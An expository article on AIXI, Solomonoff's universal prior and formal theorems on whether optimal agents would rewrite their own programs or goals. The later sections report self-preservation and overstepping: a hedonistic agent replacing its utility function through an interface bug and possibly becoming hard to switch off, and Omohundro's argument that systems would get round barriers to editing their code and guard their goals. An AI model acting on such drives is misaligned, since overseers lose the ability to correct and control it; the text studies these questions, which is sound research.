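# Do optimal agents need to self-improve? Idealised models of intelligence and the bootstrapping of practical systems

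## What is meant by an optimal agent, and what by self-improvement?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an optimal agent is an idealised mathematical decision-maker that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given everything it has observed so far and unlimited time to calculate. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Self-improvement is the idea that a machine could increase its own abilities, for instance by rewriting its program or designing a better machine to replace it. Many writers on machine intelligence have assumed that a generally intelligent machine would have to improve itself, or that people could build one only through self-improvement. Whether they are right depends partly on what the idealised models leave out.

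### Actions, percepts and rewards

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that measures how good the agent's current situation is. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), illustrates the cycle with a game. Each round, a player guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out.

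A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "guess one head for a hundred rounds, then switch if the coins look biased". With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time and any other guess wins a quarter of the time, so the first policy earns 50 cents a round on average, and no other policy earns more. If each coin landed heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads would come up in 64 per cent of rounds, and a player who noticed would switch to guessing two.

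The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, written $V^\pi_\mu$, is the average total reward over all histories the two could produce together, weighted by their probability. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Legg compares an agent that collects 0.5 in every cycle with one that averages 0.1 for 90 cycles while it explores and then collects 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 50 to 19, but after 1,000 the second leads by 919 to 500. Theorists therefore discount later rewards, fix the length of the agent's life, or consider only environments whose total reward stays below a bound.

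The optimal agent is easy to define when the environment is known. It is the policy with the highest value in that environment, and in principle a brute-force search through all possible futures will find it. A general agent doesn't know its environment and must work out from its history which one it is in.

### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff worked on this problem in the 1960s in a simpler setting, predicting how a sequence continues. The standard method is Bayes' rule, in which one gives every hypothesis a starting weight, the prior, and after each observation multiplies that weight by the probability of the observation under the hypothesis. Legg gives the example of a coin that is fair, double-headed or double-tailed, with a prior of one third for each. Four heads in a row rule out the double-tailed coin and leave the fair coin with a probability of 1/17 and the double-headed one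 with 16/17. The probability of a fifth head is then 33/34.

That calculation needs a list of hypotheses and a prior over the list. Solomonoff's proposal was to take every program a computer could run and to weight each by its length. His universal prior gives the probability that a sequence begins with the string $x$ as

$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program; $p$ ranges over the programs whose output begins with $x$; and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The probability of writing a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, which is that program's weight, and $M(x)$ is the probability that the resulting program's output starts with $x$. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the prior gives a numerical form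 to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. For example, a program that prints 1s forever fits on one short line, while one that prints the digits of π is, by Legg's estimate, at least ten times as long, so the prior strongly favours the string of 1s.

The choice of $U$ has a limited effect, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed amount of extra code. A more serious drawback is that no program can compute $M$ exactly, since some short programs run for so long that there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print $x$.

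### The AIXI rule

Hutter took the optimal agent for a known environment and put a universal prior over environments where the known environment had been. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

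$k$ is the current cycle, $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life, and $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The last sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of the programs $q$ that could be the environment. Given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, each such program prints the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Those percepts include the ones the agent has already received, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed a different past. AIXI learns only through this elimination. The weights of the remaining programs add up to the weight of one complete future.

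The bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the reward that this future would bring from now until the end.

To the left of the bracket, maxima over actions alternate with sums over percepts. The agent can choose its best action, but it has to average over the possible percepts because it cannot choose what the environment will send back. The maxima and sums must alternate in order of time, since the best action in cycle $k+1$ depends on the percept that arrives in cycle $k$. A chess program that looks ahead alternates between its own best moves and its opponent's in much the same way. The "arg max" gives the first action of the best plan.

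In words, the rule is to take the action with the greatest total reward, averaged over the percepts that may follow, assuming that every later action is also the best available and weighting each future by the simplicity of the programs that would produce it. With only two actions and two possible percepts, looking ten cycles ahead means considering about a million futures, each requiring a sum over infinitely many programs. Hutter therefore calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. It is "limit-computable", meaning that a program could print a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but there would be no way to tell when it had settled.

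AIXI is optimal in the sense that it gets the most reward on average under its prior, which does not mean it does well in every environment. Legg retells Hutter's example of an agent facing two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent nothing. An agent that already knows the environment picks the right door, but AIXI has to guess. Any general agent would have to guess too, because a choice that succeeds would fail if the doors were swapped. Other shortfalls are specific to AIXI. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), report that it does not in general explore enough to approach the best possible behaviour even in the long run, and that a bad prior can make it perform poorly forever.

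### A measure of intelligence

The same ingredients yield a way to score any agent at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu$$

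$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The score adds up a policy's value in every environment, giving simple environments the most weight. AIXI has the highest score by construction. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world-class chess, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and it is useless in the rest. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

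Legg and Hutter defend the weighting partly by pointing to intelligence tests. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. The example does seem to show only that people who write tests share the preference for simplicity. But the dispute has little bearing on self-improvement, because with any other weights the measure would still score a policy purely by the reward it collects. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings, and rewriting itself affects an agent's score only if it changes that reward.

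### Three things called self-improvement

The first sense of self-improvement is learning. A phone keyboard that learns to suggest its owner's favourite words has updated its stored word counts, but the code that turns those counts into suggestions is the same. AIXI gets better at its task only in this sense. Its history grows and the list of programs consistent with that history shrinks, while the rule that uses them does not change.

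A system can also rewrite its own program, much as a club can vote to change its voting rules. Every later decision, including decisions about the rules, then follows the new procedure. The new procedure may not be better, so it helps to call any such change "self-modification" and to keep "self-improvement" for changes that raise expected performance.

An agent can also build a successor. A baker who trains an apprentice to bake better than she does, then hands over the shop, has improved the bakery without changing herself. For a computer program, this may differ little from a rewrite, since starting an improved copy and then shutting down has much the same effect as editing itself. Both count as self-improvement if performance rises, but learning alone is best called learning.

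Learning and rewriting are hard to separate in a computer, because programs and data share the same memory. Turing (1950) asked how learning can change a machine's rules of operation if those rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules never change, and that learning changes only more modest rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". On this view, even a program that overwrites most of its own code follows one fixed policy, provided it receives only percepts from outside, because its first version and the machine that runs it already determine what it will do after every history.

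### Where the idea of bootstrapping came from

Turing also gave the practical motive for self-improvement. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that some sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might complete a program able to play the imitation game. He wanted a faster method, and suggested programming a child's mind, which he hoped would contain little built-in mechanism and plenty of room for learning, and then educating it. Most of the improvement would come from learning and from a human experimenter, who would try one child machine after another and could fix a weakness once he had traced its cause. But Turing also thought that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively, and he expected this in the near future. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the founding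 event of AI research, listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the field to study, and said that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far surpassing every human in all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Good describes machines that build successors, but his premises leave open how much better each new design would be and how much harder the next would be to produce. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which opens with Good's paragraph, treats this as a question of growth rates when intelligence is reinvested in making more intelligence. Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI"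 for a system that starts small and is designed from the beginning to alter its own architecture as well as learn new content.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examined the charge, common among AI and cognitive science researchers, that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy". The main evidence was fifty years of programs that improved for a while and then stalled, including the most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. Critics could add that no known animal improves itself without limit, and that the built-in assumptions a learner needs to learn quickly also restrict what it can learn.

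Hall nevertheless concluded that open-ended self-improvement is possible. He was most persuaded by the example of the scientific community, which has no apparent limit on what it can learn, even though each of its members does. A machine with human-level intelligence could in principle be multiplied into such a community. This is only one example, and as Hall pointed out, it supports something slower than Good's explosion, because a lone machine might get stuck in its ways, much as a lone scientist can. Hall also argued from Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which is incomputable. He saw no barrier to better and better approximations of it, and so no fixed point at which a learning machine would have to stop improving.

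If general intelligence has to bootstrap itself, it is strange that AIXI, its best-known formal model, never rewrites its own code. AIXI, which grew out of Solomonoff's work, applies the same formula in every cycle, and nothing in that formula has the agent inspect its own program, change it or design a replacement. AIXI still gets the highest possible score on the theory's own measure of intelligence. Hutter did consider whether a robot with an AIXI brain, let loose in society, would improve itself. He answered "Likely yes, since this helps to increase reward", in a list of questions he described as mostly unexplored.

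## Why does AIXI have no use for rewriting itself?

AIXI already follows the policy that it estimates will bring the most reward, so by that estimate, no change to its program could bring it more. The same reasoning applies to any agent that already follows the best policy available to it.

### A rewrite only gives another policy

Suppose an agent runs a program $p$ until it reaches a history $h$, then replaces $p$ with another program $p'$. Together, the two programs still give one action for every history, so the agent has followed a single policy all along. This also holds if the agent rewrites itself a thousand times, or rewrites the code it uses to choose rewrites.

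AIXI already follows the policy with the highest value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it, give or take some subscripts, as

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} := \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

Here $\xi$, the universal mixture, is the average of all the environments AIXI considers, weighted by the universal prior. The maximum is taken over all policies, including uncomputable ones and those an agent would follow by rewriting itself. A rewrite can therefore match AIXI's value but not exceed it.

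For this to hold throughout the agent's life, its policy must be the best one to follow after every history, not just at the start. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) includes this requirement in its definition of an optimal policy. Without it, a policy could have the highest value at the start and still prescribe a foolish action after a history that has no chance of occurring.

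AIXI gains from better models of the world, as agents often do, but it needs no rewrite to do so because its policy already prescribes different actions after different histories. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) explains that the agent cannot treat this improvement as a choice between models, because it would have to use its current model to predict which one would serve it best. Instead, AIXI improves its predictions by applying Bayes' rule in every cycle to weigh each hypothesis by how well it fits the history.

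Hibbard also proved a version of the no-gain argument for an agent that can change itself. In his set-up, a policy returns, after each history, an action and the policy to use from the next step on. The agent picks the pair with the highest value, and if several pairs tie, it keeps its current policy. Hibbard shows that the agent never switches. If switching to some policy $\pi'$ had a strictly higher value, $\pi'$ would have to do better than the current policy after some percept. But the current policy picks the best pair after every percept, so no policy can do better.

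The rule about ties matters. As *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) points out, Hibbard's proof establishes only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Another might tidy up its code while leaving every action as it was, which would gain nothing and lose nothing. AIXI has no use for rewriting itself, but nothing in the argument makes it averse to a harmless rewrite. (Agents able to alter their own goals raise further problems.)

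The argument also requires that a best policy exist. Suppose a button works only once and gives a reward of $1-1/n$ if the agent presses it at step $n$. Pressing at step 100 gives 0.99 and pressing at step 101 gives slightly more, so for every policy that presses the button there is a better one that waits longer. An agent that kept rewriting itself to wait one more step would never receive any reward. *Value Under Ignorance* excludes such cases by requiring a continuous utility function, which in effect means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. AIXI meets this requirement if it has a fixed lifetime or discounts later rewards suitably.

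The agent's goal must also stay the same over time. Suppose an agent always maximises its reward over ten steps, counting the present one. At step 1 it cares about steps 1 to 10, and at step 2 about steps 2 to 11. If it must choose at step 2 between a small reward at step 5 and a large one at step 11, then at step 1 it prefers the small one but can foresee that it will choose the large one. At step 1 it therefore expects to gain from rewriting itself. Hutter's one-line formula avoids this problem because the agent counts rewards up to the same final cycle $m$ at every cycle, and Hibbard avoids it by assuming a constant discount rate.

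### Two arms and two worlds

A small gambling problem illustrates the argument with numbers. An agent has two steps, and at each step it pulls one of two levers, called arms. The safe arm always pays 0.6. The risky arm pays 1 in world A and 0 in world B. The two worlds are equally likely, and the agent can only learn which world it is in by pulling the risky arm.

There are six deterministic policies. An agent that starts with the safe arm learns nothing and can then pull either arm. An agent that starts with the risky arm learns which world it is in, and there are four ways to use or ignore that knowledge.

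| First pull | Second pull | Total in world A | Total in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| safe | risky | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| risky | risky | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| risky | risky after a 1, safe after a 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | **1.3** |
| risky | safe after a 1, risky after a 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| risky | safe | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The best policy is to try the risky arm first and then adapt. The first pull averages 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the safe arm's 0.6. But it reveals which world the agent is in, so the second pull yields 1 in world A and 0.6 in world B. That averages 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the safe arm.

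A program fixed on "always safe" would gain 0.1 by rewriting itself into the best policy, but only before the first pull. After one safe pull, rewriting would gain nothing, because only one pull remains and the risky arm is worth less than the safe one.

Suppose a program starts out fixed on "always risky" but rewrites itself to "safe" if the first pull pays nothing. It earns 2.0 in world A and 0.6 in world B, the same as the best policy. Its pulls are identical to those of a program that never changes and contains an ordinary "if" statement, so the rewriting is just one way of carrying out the best policy.

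The program that already follows the best policy never gains by rewriting itself. At the start, every alternative has a lower average payoff. A payment of 1 shows that the program is in world A, where its policy is already to pull the risky arm again. After a payment of 0, its policy is already to switch. In world B it earns 0.6, half of what "always safe" would have earned, but this becomes clear only after the first pull, which rewriting the program can't undo.

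### Optimal in reward but not in time

Hutter addressed this question in a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Marcus Hutter*, while discussing Gödel machines, programs that Jürgen Schmidhuber designed to rewrite themselves whenever they can prove that a rewrite is useful. Hutter suggested that such a machine could start from a computable version of AIXI and keep improving it. Fridman asked whether AIXI wasn't already optimal.

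Hutter replied that AIXI is optimal in the reward it collects over its cycles and in how much it learns from its data, but not in computation time. AIXI takes infinitely long to produce a single action, and "the world continues whether you want it or not". It would be optimal in practice only with an oracle, an imaginary device that gave each answer within the agent's reaction time, perhaps 100 milliseconds.

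The answer fits the no-gain argument, because the improvement Hutter had in mind only produces the same actions sooner. $V^\pi_\xi$ has no term for the time an agent spends thinking, so the faster program scores no higher.

Even in reward, AIXI is optimal only on average under its own prior, and much depends on that qualification.

### How much "optimal" promises

Hutter hoped for more than this. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his long exposition of the theory, he writes "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", presenting this as his main claim rather than as a theorem. Theorists have since tried several definitions of "optimal" that would not depend on a choice of prior.

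One candidate is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion rules out four of the six policies in the two-arm problem. Trying the risky arm and adapting earns 2.0 in world A and 0.6 in world B. Only "always safe" beats it in either world, earning 1.2 in world B. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

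Leike and Hutter proved that in this class every other policy is Pareto optimal too. If two policies differ, they choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the highest reward forever to an agent that takes the first policy's action and no reward to an agent that takes any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well as the first in every environment. The class is broad enough to include such an environment for every policy, so even a policy that always takes the same action is Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is.

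Another candidate is the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which AIXI achieves. But both AIXI and the measure depend on the choice of universal machine, which determines the lengths of programs. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor can discover its mistakes because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

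They construct two priors to demonstrate the problem. The "indifference prior" applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. The machine behind it uses the first $m$ bits of every program as a key to scramble the agent's actions before they take effect. All keys have equal weight, so the agent estimates that each action is as likely as any other to have a given effect and that every policy has the same value. AIXI's actions then depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

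The "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. If the policy is "always turn left", the prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent turns left, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. The weight depends on a small number $\varepsilon$, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is about 99 per cent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected value of disobeying is then at most about 0.0099, and AIXI turns left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because the hell environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same percepts for an agent that obeys, so the weight stays at 99 per cent.

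An AIXI of this kind can be very bad at simple tasks. Suppose it has to predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, its average reward is one third, while tossing a coin would average one half. Leike and Hutter show that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that uses a different machine. For a suitable choice of machine, the policy "do nothing" scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

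Such priors are hard to dismiss as contrived because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, though Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these priors unnatural. One proposal is to require that a natural machine can simulate some standard reference machine with little extra code. But the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only seven extra bits to do so, and someone still has to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard.

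### Why AIXI would keep a bad prior

The two-arm problem shows why AIXI would not rewrite itself to repair a bad prior, even though a bad prior looks like the sort of flaw an agent should repair that way.

Suppose the agent starts out giving world A a probability of only 30 per cent. Trying the risky arm and adapting is now worth 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.02, less than the 1.2 from two safe pulls, so the agent pulls the safe arm twice. If it is in world A, it earns 1.2 when it could have earned 2.0.

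This agent would decline a rewrite that set its probability of world A to 50 per cent. The new program would try the risky arm first. The agent can value that behaviour only by its current probabilities, which make the new program worth 1.02 and the old one 1.2. It would therefore judge that the rewrite installs a false belief that leads to a bad bet. The same holds for any AIXI, because the policy that is best under another prior can do no better than AIXI's own policy when both are evaluated under AIXI's prior.

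Experience may not help either. The safe arm yields 0.6 in both worlds, so the agent's predictions are always correct. A longer game makes exploring more attractive. With 100 pulls, the agent would try the risky arm if it gave world A a probability above about 1.5 per cent. But an agent that starts below that threshold never tries the risky arm, so its estimate never changes. More generally, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but Leike and Hutter note that this covers only what it actually does. A dogmatic AIXI can therefore predict everything that happens to it correctly while remaining wrong about what other actions would have led to.

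The trouble extends beyond specially built priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that theorists had conjectured that AIXI would be asymptotically optimal, meaning that its behaviour would approach the best possible in every computable environment over time. In 2010, Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it is not, and extended the result to any prior that stays fixed. At some point AIXI stops exploring because it expects exploration to lose more reward than it gains, and if that estimate is wrong, it may never find out.

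Other agents do have a guarantee of this kind. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proved one for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented an agent whose value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead. AIXI could not match this under any prior, because no deterministic policy can, according to a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter cited in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). An agent with this guarantee must therefore sometimes act at random.

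AIXI would expect to lose reward by turning itself into one of these agents, because they explore more than it considers worthwhile. Declining to change may not be a mistake. Leike and Hutter observe that one such agent, BayesExp, has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They add that an agent can become asymptotically optimal by walking into a trap. An agent that has chosen the wrong one of Hutter's two doors will never get any reward again, so from then on its behaviour is as good as any other.

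The no-gain argument therefore shows only that AIXI expects no gain from rewriting itself. A designer who knew better could improve a dogmatic AIXI by replacing its prior. AIXI could not make this repair itself, because it would judge the change using the flawed prior.

### An upper bound on intelligence

If AIXI has the highest possible score, that score limits how far any other agent can improve. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked what this limit means for an intelligence explosion, beginning with games. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, the optimal strategy is simple, and nothing could behave more intelligently than a player who used it. Faster computers would play more games per second, but they wouldn't play any better.

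Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. In practice, this calculation is far too long to carry out, so real chess programs can get closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks AIXI is to other agents what perfect play is to chess programs. Intelligence has an upper bound, and successive agents can approach it, but no agent in a computable universe can reach it because no program can compute AIXI.

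Whether that rules out an explosion depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence of 1, and programs improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, with gains that shrink towards zero. On another scale, where a program with intelligence $I$ scores $1/(1-I)$, the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the scores grow without limit. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. But he adds that when rival agents are all close to the limit, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survive, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. He doubts that humans are near the limit, but says he cannot rule it out.

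Later results make "closer" more precise. Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), which he wrote with Leike, proves that AIXI itself is not. Only versions that may fall short of the best value by a small margin are limit-computable. Roughly speaking, if two actions have exactly the same value, a program that keeps refining its estimates may switch between them forever, but it can settle on one if any action close enough to the best will do.

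Leike and Hutter also show that computable policies can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. With discounting, what happens after a large enough number of cycles hardly affects the total, so a program could copy AIXI's actions from a stored table up to that point and do anything afterwards. Such a table exists, but its existence doesn't give us a way to work out its entries.

Hutter's bound also depends on a prior. AIXI scores highest on a scale that uses the same universal machine as AIXI, but Leike and Hutter show that it scores close to zero on a scale chosen to disadvantage it. Each scale therefore has a maximum score, but the agent that comes closest to it may differ from one scale to another.

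Self-improvement is relevant to agents that perform below AIXI's level, because they have room to improve. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter expects it of "sub-AIXIs", agents that aim to be AIXI and fall short only because their computing power is limited. The no-gain argument does not apply to them, just as it does not apply to the program that always pulls the safe arm.

### Three assumptions behind the argument

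The argument assumes that the program cannot be altered. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over each later action, which presupposes that the same rule will still choose that action. If a virus, a power surge or one of the agent's own actions could change or damage the rule, the formula would be based on good choices that the agent might not make. Hibbard relaxes the assumption by letting the agent install any successor it likes, but he still assumes that the environment cannot read or modify the agent's program.

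AIXI is also separate from its environment. It sends actions in and gets percepts back, but nothing in the environment runs its program. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers possible contains an AIXI. Hibbard notes that the usual framework omits the agent's physical implementation, although a real agent might well want to change its hardware, for example to add computing power or to observe more of its environment.

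Finally, AIXI's definition ignores computation completely, a criticism Hutter acknowledged in the 2020 interview. He called a notion of intelligence without computational limits extremely useful, and said that one with limits would be more useful still, but that nobody had yet found one that was even halfway satisfactory. His own AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. In the two-arm problem, counting even a modest amount of thinking time reverses the result. If working out the best policy used up the first pull, the agent would have one pull left, worth 0.6 on average at best. The program that always pulls the safe arm, without working anything out, would get 1.2.

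## Would an optimal agent rewrite itself if it could?

AIXI has no action that changes its own program, but a robot with arms and a computer for a brain would have many. It could plug itself into a terminal and edit its code, or drive into a rock and damage its processor. Whether an optimal agent would rewrite itself depends on how it values the future after a rewrite.

### Actions that choose the next policy

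Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter modelled such an agent in their 2016 paper *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. As in Hibbard's set-up, every action has two parts:

$$a_t=(\check{a}_t,\;p_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check{a}_t$, is what the agent does in the world at step $t$, such as moving a chess piece. The second, $p_{t+1}$, is the name of the policy that will choose its next action. To remain unchanged, the agent names its current policy. The names can be computer programs, which an interpreter turns into behaviour. The model needs names because an action can't contain an arbitrary policy. A policy assigns an action to every history, so if each action could contain any policy, the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself.

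An agent might also change its goal. In this version of the model, the second part of the action is a utility function $u_{t+1}$, which gives every history a score between 0 and 1. From the next step on, the agent follows the best policy for that function. A reward-seeking agent is the special case whose utility is its latest reward. Changing the goal can produce any behaviour that changing the policy can, because every policy is the best one for some utility function. For example, the policy "always resign" is best for a function that gives 1 after a resignation and 0 after anything else.

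Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types a move, such as "Knight F3", and gets back the state of the board and a reward, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

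The model gives the agent more power over itself than a real agent would have. The agent can make any rewrite at any step, and it knows which policy or goal each rewrite would install. If even this agent leaves its goal alone, an agent with fewer options should do so too. The model also assumes that the utility function does not penalise rewrites and that the environment does not respond to them, so an opponent cannot read the agent's program and adapt to it.

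### Three ways to value the future

Suppose the agent is deciding at step $t$ and considers a current or later step $k$. Let $h_k$ be the history before step $k$, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. $Q$ is the expected value of taking action $a_k$, and $V^\pi$ is the expected value of letting policy $\pi$ choose from then on.

A *hedonistic* agent calculates

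$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h_k a_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{k+1}(h_{k+1})+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{k+1})\right]$$

The agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. A runner who reasoned this way would be as happy to stop caring about her times as to run faster.

An *ignorant* agent calculates

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_k a_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_{k+1})+\gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_{k+1})\right]$$

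The agent evaluates the whole future with its current utility function, $u_t$, but predicts that it will keep acting according to $\pi$ even after replacing $\pi$ with another policy.

A *realistic* agent calculates

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h_k a_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_{k+1})+\gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h_{k+1})\right]$$

It also scores the future by its present utility function, but it predicts that the policy it installs, $\pi_{k+1}$, will choose the next action.

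Suppose the chess agent gets an average utility of 0.5 per step while it plays to win, and 0.1 once it no longer cares about winning. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of installing "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent expects to score every later position as perfect, so the command doubles the value it expects. The ignorant agent wrongly assumes it would still play to win. The realistic agent expects 0.5 from its present move and a total of only 0.9 from the careless play that would follow.

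### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each type. For a hedonistic agent, installing "always 1" at every step is an optimal policy in any environment, because it gives the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Afterwards, the agent doesn't care which chess moves it makes. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its imaginary success, and people might find it hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone switched it off.

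An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that take the same action in the world but install different successors, so it is indifferent between keeping its program, improving it and wrecking it. It has no motive to type the command, but it might do so by accident, and would then earn 1.4 instead of the 5 it expected. An agent that plans with AIXI's formula is ignorant in this sense, because it calculates values as if it will use the same rule for every later choice.

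If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally, by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would make a mistake after one particular percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so the possible mistake makes the new policy worth less than the original, and an optimal agent will not install it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Unlike Hibbard's proof, this proof does not depend on how the agent breaks ties. The new policy may still prescribe bad actions for situations that cannot arise.

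Being able to self-modify therefore does not give an agent a reason to do so. Like AIXI, a realistic agent that is already optimal is at best indifferent among the rewrites that keep its behaviour optimal. The hedonistic agent does have a reason to rewrite itself, but only because it evaluates its future by the goals it will have then. The rewrite makes things worse by the standard of its original goal.

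An agent that explores by Thompson sampling is not optimal by its own estimate. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent of this kind may rewrite itself to stop exploring, and might then lose its guarantee of learning to act well in the long run.

### Omohundro's two drives

The theorems formalise part of an older argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves and protect their goals. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they are present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

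Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of his talk presenting the paper, that changes to a system's software or hardware are lasting, so a more efficient algorithm or a faster rate of learning improves its performance forever. A system with almost any goal therefore has a strong reason to look for such changes. He did not think designers could prevent this. If they blocked access to the machine code, the system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against editing itself, it might build a separate agent to run the improved code.

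A change of goal lasts just as long, which makes it dangerous. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. From then on, it works against what it used to value. A system that foresaw this would try to protect its goal, and would first have to work out exactly what its goal was.

He also expected systems to express their goals as utility functions, because inconsistent preferences are costly. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all her money travelling in circles. Economists have proved that an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it maximises expected utility.

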